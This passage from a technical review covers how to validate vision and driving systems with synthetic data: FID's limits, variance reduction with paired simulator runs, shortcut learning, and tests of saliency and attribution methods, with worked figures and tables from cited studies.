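Measuring λ requires correct answers for real inputs, and a tester who has those can measure F's real error directly. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the cases of interest. In the hidden-car example, λ is 0.1 even though D is zero, because no classifier can answer both "car" and "no car" to the same image. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also concludes that bringing the inputs closer together may not be enough if no classifier does well in both settings.

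Choosing a smaller class does not remove the difficulty. If H contains only F, D is zero because F never disagrees with itself. But λ is then F's synthetic error plus its real error, so the bound reduces to the trivial claim that the real error is at most itself plus twice the synthetic error.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Developers of image generators usually measure the distance between two sets of images with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. To compute it, a tester runs both sets through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. The tester then calculates the mean m of each set's features and their covariance matrix C, which describes how the features vary together. With the subscripts r for real and s for synthetic,

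FID = ‖mᵣ − mₛ‖² + Tr(Cᵣ + Cₛ − 2(CᵣCₛ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

The formula includes neither the correct answers nor the system under test, so a synthetic test set has the same FID for every system. It also uses only the means and covariances of the features. As *MIND* (2026) points out, two very different distributions can have the same means and covariances. Suppose one feature measures glare. It is −1 in half of the synthetic images and +1 in the other half. In the real set, it is 0 in 99% of the images, −10 in 0.5% and +10 in 0.5%. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance for this feature is zero. A system that fails when glare exceeds 5 would fail on one real image in 200 and on none of the synthetic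 ones.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes this limitation as structural. A larger test set will not remove it.

The choice of network matters too. According to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), training for recognition makes features insensitive to texture and sharpness. That helps a network recognise a dog in any light, but a lane-keeping system may depend on the texture of road paint. FID can also change when nothing relevant has changed. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites work in which different ways of resizing the same images shifted FID by several points, and other work showing that its sampling bias depends on the generator. A difference in FID between two simulators may therefore reflect a difference in bias. FID may still track a system's behaviour in practice, but only experiments on that system can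 show whether it does.

### Equal scores without a single shared failure

A system can have the same average score on real and synthetic data and still fail on different inputs. Suppose 100 scenes each have a photograph and a synthetic counterpart, and the system fails on the photographs of scenes 1 to 5 and the synthetic images of scenes 6 to 10. Its error rate is 5% on both sets, but the synthetic images produce five false alarms and give false confidence about the five scenes whose photographs the system gets wrong.

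| | Fails on the photograph | Passes on the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the synthetic image | 0 | 5 |
| Passes on the synthetic image | 5 | 90 |

The two results still agree for 90 of the 100 scenes, because most scenes are easy. Of the 95 scenes that pass in the simulator, 5 (5.3%) fail in reality. This is slightly more than the 5% of all scenes that fail in reality, so a simulated pass is no reason for extra confidence in a scene.

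This outcome can occur even without an unusually bad simulator. If someone picked five of the 100 scenes at random and called them the simulated failures, there would be a 77% chance that none was a real failure. A tester with only a few failures therefore cannot tell whether the lack of overlap is due to a useless simulator or to chance.

It also matters why the real and simulated failures differ. If the system fails on low sun in both sets, and the generator only put the sun in different scenes, fixing the simulated failures will also fix the real ones. If the real failures come from worn paint and the simulated ones from badly drawn shadows, the equal scores are a coincidence, and the same work will raise the simulated score to 100% but leave the real one at 95%.

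### Correcting the simulator's results

Instead of trying to make simulated results match real ones, a tester can measure the difference on some real runs and subtract it. For a run in the real world with result Y, let Z be the result of simulating the same scenario. The tester has n such paired runs and many more runs in the simulator alone. The method of *control variates*, an old technique for making random sampling more efficient, estimates the real average as

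mean of Y − β × (mean of Z in the pairs − mean of Z in the other simulated runs).

If the paired scenarios turn out worse than usual in the simulator, they were probably also harder than usual in reality, and the second term adjusts for this. If all the scenarios are random draws from the same distribution, the term in brackets is zero on average, so a fixed β introduces no bias even if the simulator is badly wrong.

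With so many simulated runs that their mean is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, Z) + β² Var(Z)].

This is smallest at β = Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Z), where it equals

(1/n) × [Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Z)² / Var(Z)] = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n.

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At ρ = 0.8, the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.36, so 100 paired runs give as precise an estimate as 100 / 0.36, or about 278, real runs alone. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with n paired runs and only k additional simulated runs, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²k/(k + n). With 1,000 additional simulated runs, the 100 pairs would therefore be as precise as about 239 real runs.

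*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) is a closely related method. Its basic form sets β to 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the average of real minus simulated results in the pairs. Suppose a robot succeeds in 97% of the simulated-only runs, and in the paired runs it succeeds 96% of the time in the simulator and 91% in reality. The corrected estimate is 97 − 5, or 92%. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea when an AI labels most of the test data and people label a small part.

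Giving the simulator full weight is simple but can do harm when the correlation is low. The table shows how many real runs 100 pairs are worth if simulated runs are abundant and the two kinds of result have the same variance.

| Correlation | With the best β | With β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 | 5,000 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, a tester who sets β to 1 would do better to ignore the simulator. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a procedure that avoids this problem by adjusting how much it relies on synthetic data as evidence comes in, and using only real data if necessary.

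The simulator in the previous example has a perfect average, but its correlation with reality is −0.05, so 100 pairs are worth only 100.3 real runs. If the simulated car instead always stopped exactly two metres farther from an obstacle than the real car does, every result would be wrong, but the correlation would be 1. With abundant simulated runs, a single pair would then be enough to correct the average. Mahboob and colleagues, who use simulations to decide how much weight each real run gets, likewise argue that a simulator can be "wrong but informative".

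### Measured savings

The largest savings so far come from simulators that replay real drives. The *Sim2Val* team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, paired 138 real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives, and added 781 simulated ones. This cut the variance of the estimated mean distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9%. Matching that precision without the simulator would have taken 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. A correlation this high is easier to reach for a distance than for a rare failure, and the simulator was reconstructing drives by the same driving system.

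The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. The correlation between its simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

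Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects, with 60 pairs in each experiment. They saved more than 25% of the hardware trials at a correlation of 0.72 and more than 20% at 0.59. At −0.05, none of their methods did better than hardware trials alone. The variance formula suggests a saving of nearly half at 0.72. Part of the shortfall probably comes from keeping β at 1 and from using confidence intervals that are valid for any number of runs. They warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* lack this guarantee because they rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. In their tests, adding simulated runs sometimes made these intervals contain the true mean less often.

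A small experiment in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) appears to show a much larger gain, but it compared only three estimates, too few to measure a spread reliably. Each estimate combined a different set of 20 paired runs of a robot arm with 1,000 simulated runs. The standard deviation of the estimated success rate fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for one control policy and from 5.8 to 2.9 for another. With a success rate near 60%, chance alone gives batches of 20 real runs a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the 5.8 was low by chance.

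Pairing is sometimes impossible, for example because nobody can reproduce the exact positions of real objects in the simulator. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the paired simulation with a model that predicts the result from a description of the scene. They trained it partly on tests of a driving system in the United States, and used it to estimate the average error of the system's planned path in Germany. The variance of the estimate fell by 15% to 20%, so 100 German tests gave about the same precision as 118 to 125 would have given without the model. In another experiment, results from five earlier versions of a driving system reduced the variance for the newest version by 38.4%, though that experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real-world tests. Even without pairing, *X4Val* needs some measured results from the setting being evaluated.

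### What the correction cannot reach

All these methods estimate an average, and a better estimate doesn't show which scenes fail. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses corrected simulator results to choose the next real test. On KITTI and its virtual copy, the model that guided the search recognised 49% of the failures, compared with 18% without the virtual images. The correlation there was about 0.5. In nuPlan, a driving benchmark where replays were used in place of interactive simulations that need more computation, the correlation averaged only about 0.15 in the regions with failures, and the replays helped little. *Sim2Val* reports correlations of 0.43 and 0.79 for two measures in particular types of nuPlan scene. The figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a simulator can track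 ordinary driving well and still predict failures poorly.

When failures are very rare, the paired real runs may include none. The real result is then the same every time, so the tester cannot estimate its correlation with anything. Even a known correlation of 0.8 would only reduce the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for estimating a fatality rate to about 3.2 billion, and the tester would have to simulate those miles as well.

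The paired runs must also be a random sample of the conditions that the average covers. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that real test data often violate this assumption by over-representing interesting or dangerous situations. Importance weighting might correct the imbalance, but not for situations missing from the data. Nobody has real runs of Waymo's car in a tornado, so there is no measured difference to subtract from the simulated result, and a correction measured on ordinary streets may not apply. Such failures would also barely affect the overall average. If one scene in ten million involves a tornado, failing in all of them rather than none raises the error rate by only 0.00001 percentage points.

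## Experiments with known shortcuts and tests of explanation methods

Even a perfectly estimated average score does not show what evidence a system used. Most of what researchers know about the evidence systems use comes from experiments on image classifiers, with cues that someone could find, remove and put back.

### A classifier that relied on a source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. They were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one,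 was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

The team then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and works backwards through the model, dividing the score at each step among the values that produced it, until every pixel has a share. The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from car to horse.

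The benchmark's scores could not reveal this, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading his questioners' faces, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the problem with a toy example, a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, using location, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures made in the same way. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places,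 the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the locations. A test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the link between that cue and the answer, so a test that varied only the size of the shapes would have exposed a network that counted pixels, but not one that relied on location.

Their examples from practice include a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

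### Fifty networks that differ only by chance

The training data do not fully determine which evidence a system will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT. The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of images, with the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points, in brackets.

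| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| The same, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| The same, with altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones. Copies with similar accuracy could still give different answers. On average, two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs from the categories that ObjectNet covers and about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

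D'Amour and colleagues found the same result with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of such pictures does not easily explain the difference.

This matters for simulators because rendering also alters images. If a renderer makes images slightly blocky, one software release may beat another in the simulator only because it handles blocky images better. Retraining can also change the evidence a system uses without changing its ordinary score, so a check of one release does not cover the next.

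These experiments used networks that are now old, but newly trained classifiers still learn shortcuts when researchers plant them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of a growing share of the dog pictures used for training. As the share rose, accuracy fell on dogs without the square and on ships with it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained eleven classifiers with a colour block for each class in 0% to 100% of the training images, and reliance on the block grew with its frequency. In *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), classifiers that combine images and text scored 97.7% and 98.6% on benchmarks with planted shortcuts that they had learned to exploit. All these cues were designed to be easy to learn, so the results do not show how often large current models rely on shortcuts in ordinary use.

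### Keeping, dropping or adding a shortcut

Synthetic test images can preserve or break the link between a cue and the correct answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes test sets of both kinds. Its images show clothing from ten classes on photographic backgrounds, with a cue, such as a coloured patch, that indicates the correct class in up to 95% of the training images. One test set keeps this rate, and the other assigns the cue at random, so that it is right 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the cue would score up to 95% on the first set and 10% on the second, while one that used only the clothing would score about the same on both.

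A generator trained on the PASCAL photographs might keep the shortcut by drawing source tags on a fifth of its horses. The Fisher vector model would then do about as well as on the real photographs, and the test would not reveal that it relies on the tag. A renderer that builds horses from 3D models would drop the tag, and the Fisher vector model would miss horses that it finds in the photographs. Those misses would be false alarms if people will use the model on a photo library whose horse pictures carry the tag, but an accurate warning if they will use it with a camera in a field.

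A generator can add something that resembles a cue the system already uses, even though a fixed system cannot learn new cues from its test images. The neural network in the horse experiment needed square images, so the preprocessing extended the shorter side by repeating the border pixels. The network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the resulting strips of plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a different kind of padding strongly changed its output. A renderer that draws every sky in one flat shade of blue might therefore make aeroplanes easier for this network to recognise than they are in photographs.

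A tester who knows about a shortcut can decide whether to keep it or break it. Testers use explanation methods to find shortcuts that nobody knows about.

### How the methods work

*Gradient maps* show the gradient of a chosen output, such as the steering angle, with respect to each pixel. For a neural network, computing this gradient takes one backward pass through the layers. Pixels with larger gradients appear brighter in the map.

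A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a car's braking force is F(x) = min(x, 1), where x is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. At x = 2 the brake is fully on, and a slightly larger or smaller x makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. But without the pedestrian, x would be 0 and the car would not brake at all. *Integrated gradients* deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b to the actual input and multiplying by the distance:

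(x − b) × ∫₀¹ F′(b + t(x − b)) dt.

With b = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole braking force. With b = 1, the result is 0 because the brake is already fully on at the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of explanation methods to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the choice of baseline.

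Several other methods modify the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM computes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so its maps show coarse regions rather than single pixels.

*Perturbation methods* change part of the input and run the system again. The simplest covers one square of the image with grey, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for every square. LIME makes many altered copies of the image and fits a simple linear formula to the system's outputs. These methods measure what the system does, but partly on images unlike any it would normally receive. The system may also react to the grey square itself. Covering one part at a time can also miss evidence if other evidence in the image can take its place.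 In the earlier two-feature example with lane at 1 and sky at 0.98, covering either one barely changes the output, but covering both lowers it to 0.

*Counterfactual methods* include the smallest-change approach that Safaei and colleagues chose. For an input x and a target output t, a typical search looks for the change c that minimises

[F(x + c) − t]² + k‖c‖²,

where k sets the penalty for large changes. It starts with c = 0 and adjusts the pixels step by step until the output is close to t. The map shows where c is large. The tester can run the system on x + c to confirm that the change works, but other changes might have worked too, so a blank area in the map does not prove that the system ignores that part of the image. The search may also end in a faint speckle across the whole image, as in an adversarial example. Some methods therefore allow only smooth changes, such as blurring a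 region.

### Does the map depend on the model?

An edge detector, a simple filter that outlines whatever is in a picture, can produce what looks like a good explanation without using the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to catch explanation methods with the same fault. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

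Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input, which copies some of the picture into the map.

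Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map for a random network may well highlight the same strokes as a correct map for a trained one. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In others, the network had to report whether the lower half of a digit was missing, or which shape appeared beside it. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation, like those from plain gradients, did change with the model and marked the right object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to show which method is better.

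Their results show that guided backpropagation does not always ignore the model. They do not show that it is reliable on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely changed. *Feature salience* (2026) raises doubts about other methods too. It compares networks trained on images where a watermark predicted the class, where it appeared equally often in all classes, and where there was none. Every method tested gave the watermark high importance in all three cases, and most of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge filter. Some of these results could be correct, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one. The high importance is harder to justify when the watermark was equally common in all classes, because the network then had little reason to rely on it.

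### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help a user who does not know what to look for. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. They then pasted the tag onto other X-rays to confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding it changed the network's answer to the tagged class in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if it did so in less than 10%.

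The researchers compared maps using structural similarity, where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak resemblance. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the tag.

| Maps compared, for hand X-rays | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |

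The first row suggests that both methods can find the tag. But the values in the second row are not much lower, even though the normal network doesn't use the tag. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gradient maps were closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag in a gradient map is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on the tag.

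The third row represents a user whose images happen not to contain the shortcut. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps look very similar. The gradient maps differ more, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare them with, and no map can mark a tag that is not in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background rather than a visible object, all the methods performed poorly, even if the user knew about the shortcut.

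The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). People who saw only a faulty classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, which is not a rejection. After an explicit warning about possible shortcuts, only one group rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. That group used a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen in advance, such as a tag.

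Other results are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a measure designed to compare all kinds of explanation, and concludes that some may detect unknown shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found two shortcuts that nobody had reported, though the images they explained contained the cues and they did not rely only on inspecting heatmaps one by one. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the padding around the aeroplanes. A program that grouped similar heatmaps revealed it. For horses, the program found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles, the source tag in portrait-format images, and the source tag in landscape-format images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also criticises the usual image-by-image inspection, and proposes statistical tests on maps combined over a whole dataset.

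Synthetic tests therefore also require explanation maps of the real images. If the generator has dropped the source tag, maps of the synthetic images cannot reveal that the system relies on the tag in photographs.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, have two properties that reassure many users. They are *complete*, meaning that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on the baseline. They are also *linear*, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any method with both properties can fail to predict how a system responds to a change in its input any better than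 guessing would.

A single feature is enough to show why. Let z be the strength of the lane markings, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and consider three systems:

- A(z) = z
- B(z) = min(2z, 1)
- C(z) = 3z up to z = 0.5, and 2 − z above that

All three systems output 0 at the baseline and 1 at z = 1. Completeness therefore requires any such method to give the lane markings a contribution of 1 in each system. But if the markings become slightly stronger, A's output rises, B's stays the same and C's falls. The plain gradient distinguishes the systems because it is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

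The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the actual input and any desired contribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a system that has both by adjusting its outputs farther away, where the baseline lies. The class of systems must be flexible enough to contain such functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. A user who sees only the contribution therefore cannot tell whether the output would rise or fall. If a test based on the contribution correctly recognises rising outputs at some rate, it mistakes some falling outputs for rising ones at least as often.

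The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to explain than the constructed ones. The team tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and comparing the contributions with what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, and the results might differ for whole objects or regions, which are usually what a tester wants to know about.

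*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, about features that vary together, such as lane markings and the kerb beside them. Equally accurate networks may rely on either feature, much as the copies in the random-seed experiment differed in what they had learned. A ranking therefore cannot be both faithful to each network and stable across them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. A ranking can still be correct for one fixed system, but it may not hold for a retrained version.

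Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the system many times to answer it. If the system's output cannot change abruptly, any substantial effect extends over a range of input values and can be detected with enough random trials. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten watermark pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, with a detection rate of over 90% and no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for larger areas a tester would have to change many pixels together, for example by removing the whole watermark.

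### Images with known evidence

Researchers can also score explanation methods on images designed so that only one part can determine the answer. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or hollow, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every shape had the same selection of backgrounds, so the backgrounds gave no clue to the class. The four networks classified about 99% of new images correctly, so they must have used the shapes. A correct explanation map should therefore mark only the shapes.

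The researchers used these images mainly to check the scores that others use to judge explanations of ordinary photographs. One common score, Average Drop, fades out whatever a map does not mark and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that marks the whole image leaves it intact and so gets a perfect score. On ImageNet photographs, even a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as genuine methods. On the images with shapes, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers. A better score, ROAD, compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with the effect of removing the least important pixels first.

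Domeniconi and colleagues then built a combined score, ARCC, which agreed best with the known answers, and used it to evaluate ten explanation methods on ImageNet. A method's score depended heavily on the network. DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, scored 0.54 on one network and 0.07 on another. A method that has worked on one system therefore needs to be tested again on a different one.

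Tests with known answers also have limits. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, so a correct explanation map may not cover the whole shape. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes. An explanation method's success with a triangle on a cartoon background is only weak evidence that it would work for a pedestrian at dusk.

### What a map needs in support

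An explanation map can suggest what a system may be relying on, but it is only one method's estimate for that system and one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, considers such maps useful for debugging and initial audits but insufficient for explaining what happens inside a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes the sensitivity or contribution that these methods estimate from the effect of a controlled intervention.

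The strongest support therefore comes from changing the suspected evidence and checking whether the system's answer changes. In the horse experiment, the heatmap highlighted the source tag, but cutting the tag out and pasting it elsewhere established that the model depended on it. Repeating such an edit on many images shows how often it changes the answer. The tester should also make an edit of the same size elsewhere in each image, in case the system is reacting to the editing. This is easy in a simulator, which can render the same street with and without a road sign. But that shows only what the system uses in the simulator, so the tester has to edit the matching photographs as well.

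To test whether the method can find the relevant kind of evidence, a tester can train one copy of the system with a planted cue and another in which the cue is uninformative, then check that their maps differ. Safaei and colleagues ran a planted-cue control on their own method. Success with such copies makes the method more credible but does not confirm any particular map, because the copies are different networks from the system under test.

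Agreement between methods is the weakest of the three. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attributions that SHAP and several other methods gave to a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Methods that agreed with one another were no more likely to agree with the measured effects. The watermark experiment suggests one reason, since methods that all respond to edges will make the same mistake. Disagreement is easier to use because it shows that the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

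In the language-model experiment, the methods located sentiment that researchers had inserted into a text well above chance, but could not locate deletions. If the same is true of images, a map of a synthetic scene will be better at revealing an artefact the generator added than a cue it dropped. Interventions have a similar limitation, because a tester can edit only what someone has thought of editing.

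## Do realistic images produce the same outputs?

Comparing a synthetic image with a photograph is much easier than finding out what evidence a system uses. Testers could choose a generator by its realism alone if similar images reliably produced similar outputs. This is guaranteed only when the images differ by less than the system's robustness radius, which testers rarely know. Researchers have therefore run fixed systems on real and synthetic versions of the same scenes to see whether the outputs agree more when the images are more alike.

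### Ninety street scenes and three detectors

Cheng and colleagues tried out their definitions on 90 photographs from KITTI. They made synthetic-looking counterparts from the photographs themselves, so that every car stayed in the same place. They made one set with neural style transfer, which repainted each photograph in the style of the CARLA simulator. They made two more with ControlNet, which steers an image generator with a guide picture, here either the outlines in the photograph or a map of distances.

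They ran three standard object detectors (FCOS, Faster R-CNN and SSD300) on all the images and counted inconsistent detections, meaning objects that a detector found in one image of a pair but missed in the other. For safety-aware fidelity, they counted only objects above a certain size in the image. They then multiplied the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images by factors from 0.8 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, and tried all 125 combinations. The table shows the best and worst settings for the CARLA-style images, with the factors in the order contrast, brightness, sharpness.

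| Detector | Criterion | Best setting | Inconsistent detections | Worst setting | Inconsistent detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Safety-aware | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 | 123 |
| FCOS | Output | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 112 | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 | 131 |
| SSD300 | Safety-aware | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 130 |
| SSD300 | Output | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 117 | 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 | 141 |
| Faster R-CNN | Safety-aware | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 244 |
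| Faster R-CNN | Output | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9 | 462 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.1 | 516 |

FCOS was most consistent on images with extra contrast, and SSD300 on images with reduced contrast. The best setting for SSD300 also depends on the criterion, since slightly darker images work best for large objects and brighter ones for all objects together. For FCOS, the same setting is best for both. No single version of these images is therefore most faithful for every detector, although a measure of input fidelity would have to rank one version first.

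The choice of generator usually mattered more than the filters. At the best settings for safety-aware fidelity, FCOS had 105 inconsistent detections on the CARLA-style images, 216 on the images made from outlines and 230 on those made from distances. SSD300 had 105, 107 and 240. The images made from outlines were therefore almost as good as the CARLA-style ones for SSD300, but they gave FCOS about twice as many inconsistent detections.

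Cheng and colleagues call their use of object size an oversimplified substitute for a safety analysis. A nearby child can take up less of an image than a lorry farther away. They also chose the best of 125 settings on the same 90 scenes they report results for, so some of the improvement may be luck. They leave testing on separate scenes to future work. The experiment shows that the best adjustment depends on the system, but because they did not measure how similar the images were, it can't show how well similarity predicts agreement.

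These comparisons depend on pairing, which often failed for a fourth set of images. For this set, ChatGPT described each photograph, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. Cheng and colleagues could not precisely control the number or position of the cars, so a car in the photograph often had no counterpart in the picture. They had to compare overall rates of missed nearby objects instead.

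### Thirteen image scores and two driving tasks

In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested whether common image-quality scores predict a system's behaviour. They used two image translators to make simulated images look like photographs: pix2pix, which learns from matched examples, and CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched collections. They saved each translator at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training, which gave them six generators of varying quality for each task.

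One task was vehicle detection with the YOLOv3 network, on 1,064 pairs from KITTI and its virtual copy. The other was lane keeping with DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. For this task, the researchers made 197 pairs by hand, matching frames from an indoor track for a one-sixteenth-scale car with frames from a simulation of that track.

Lambertenghi and Stocco measured prediction error (the distance from the correct answer), confidence (the system's certainty about its output) and attention error, each relative to the result on the real image. For attention error, they made a Grad-CAM map, kept the areas above half intensity, and compared them with a mask of the vehicles or the road. They were comparing explanations of real and synthetic images before Safaei and colleagues defined decisive-feature fidelity, but they compared each map with the mask, not with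 the other map. A detector that relied on the left-hand car in one image and an equally large right-hand car in the other could therefore have the same attention error on both.

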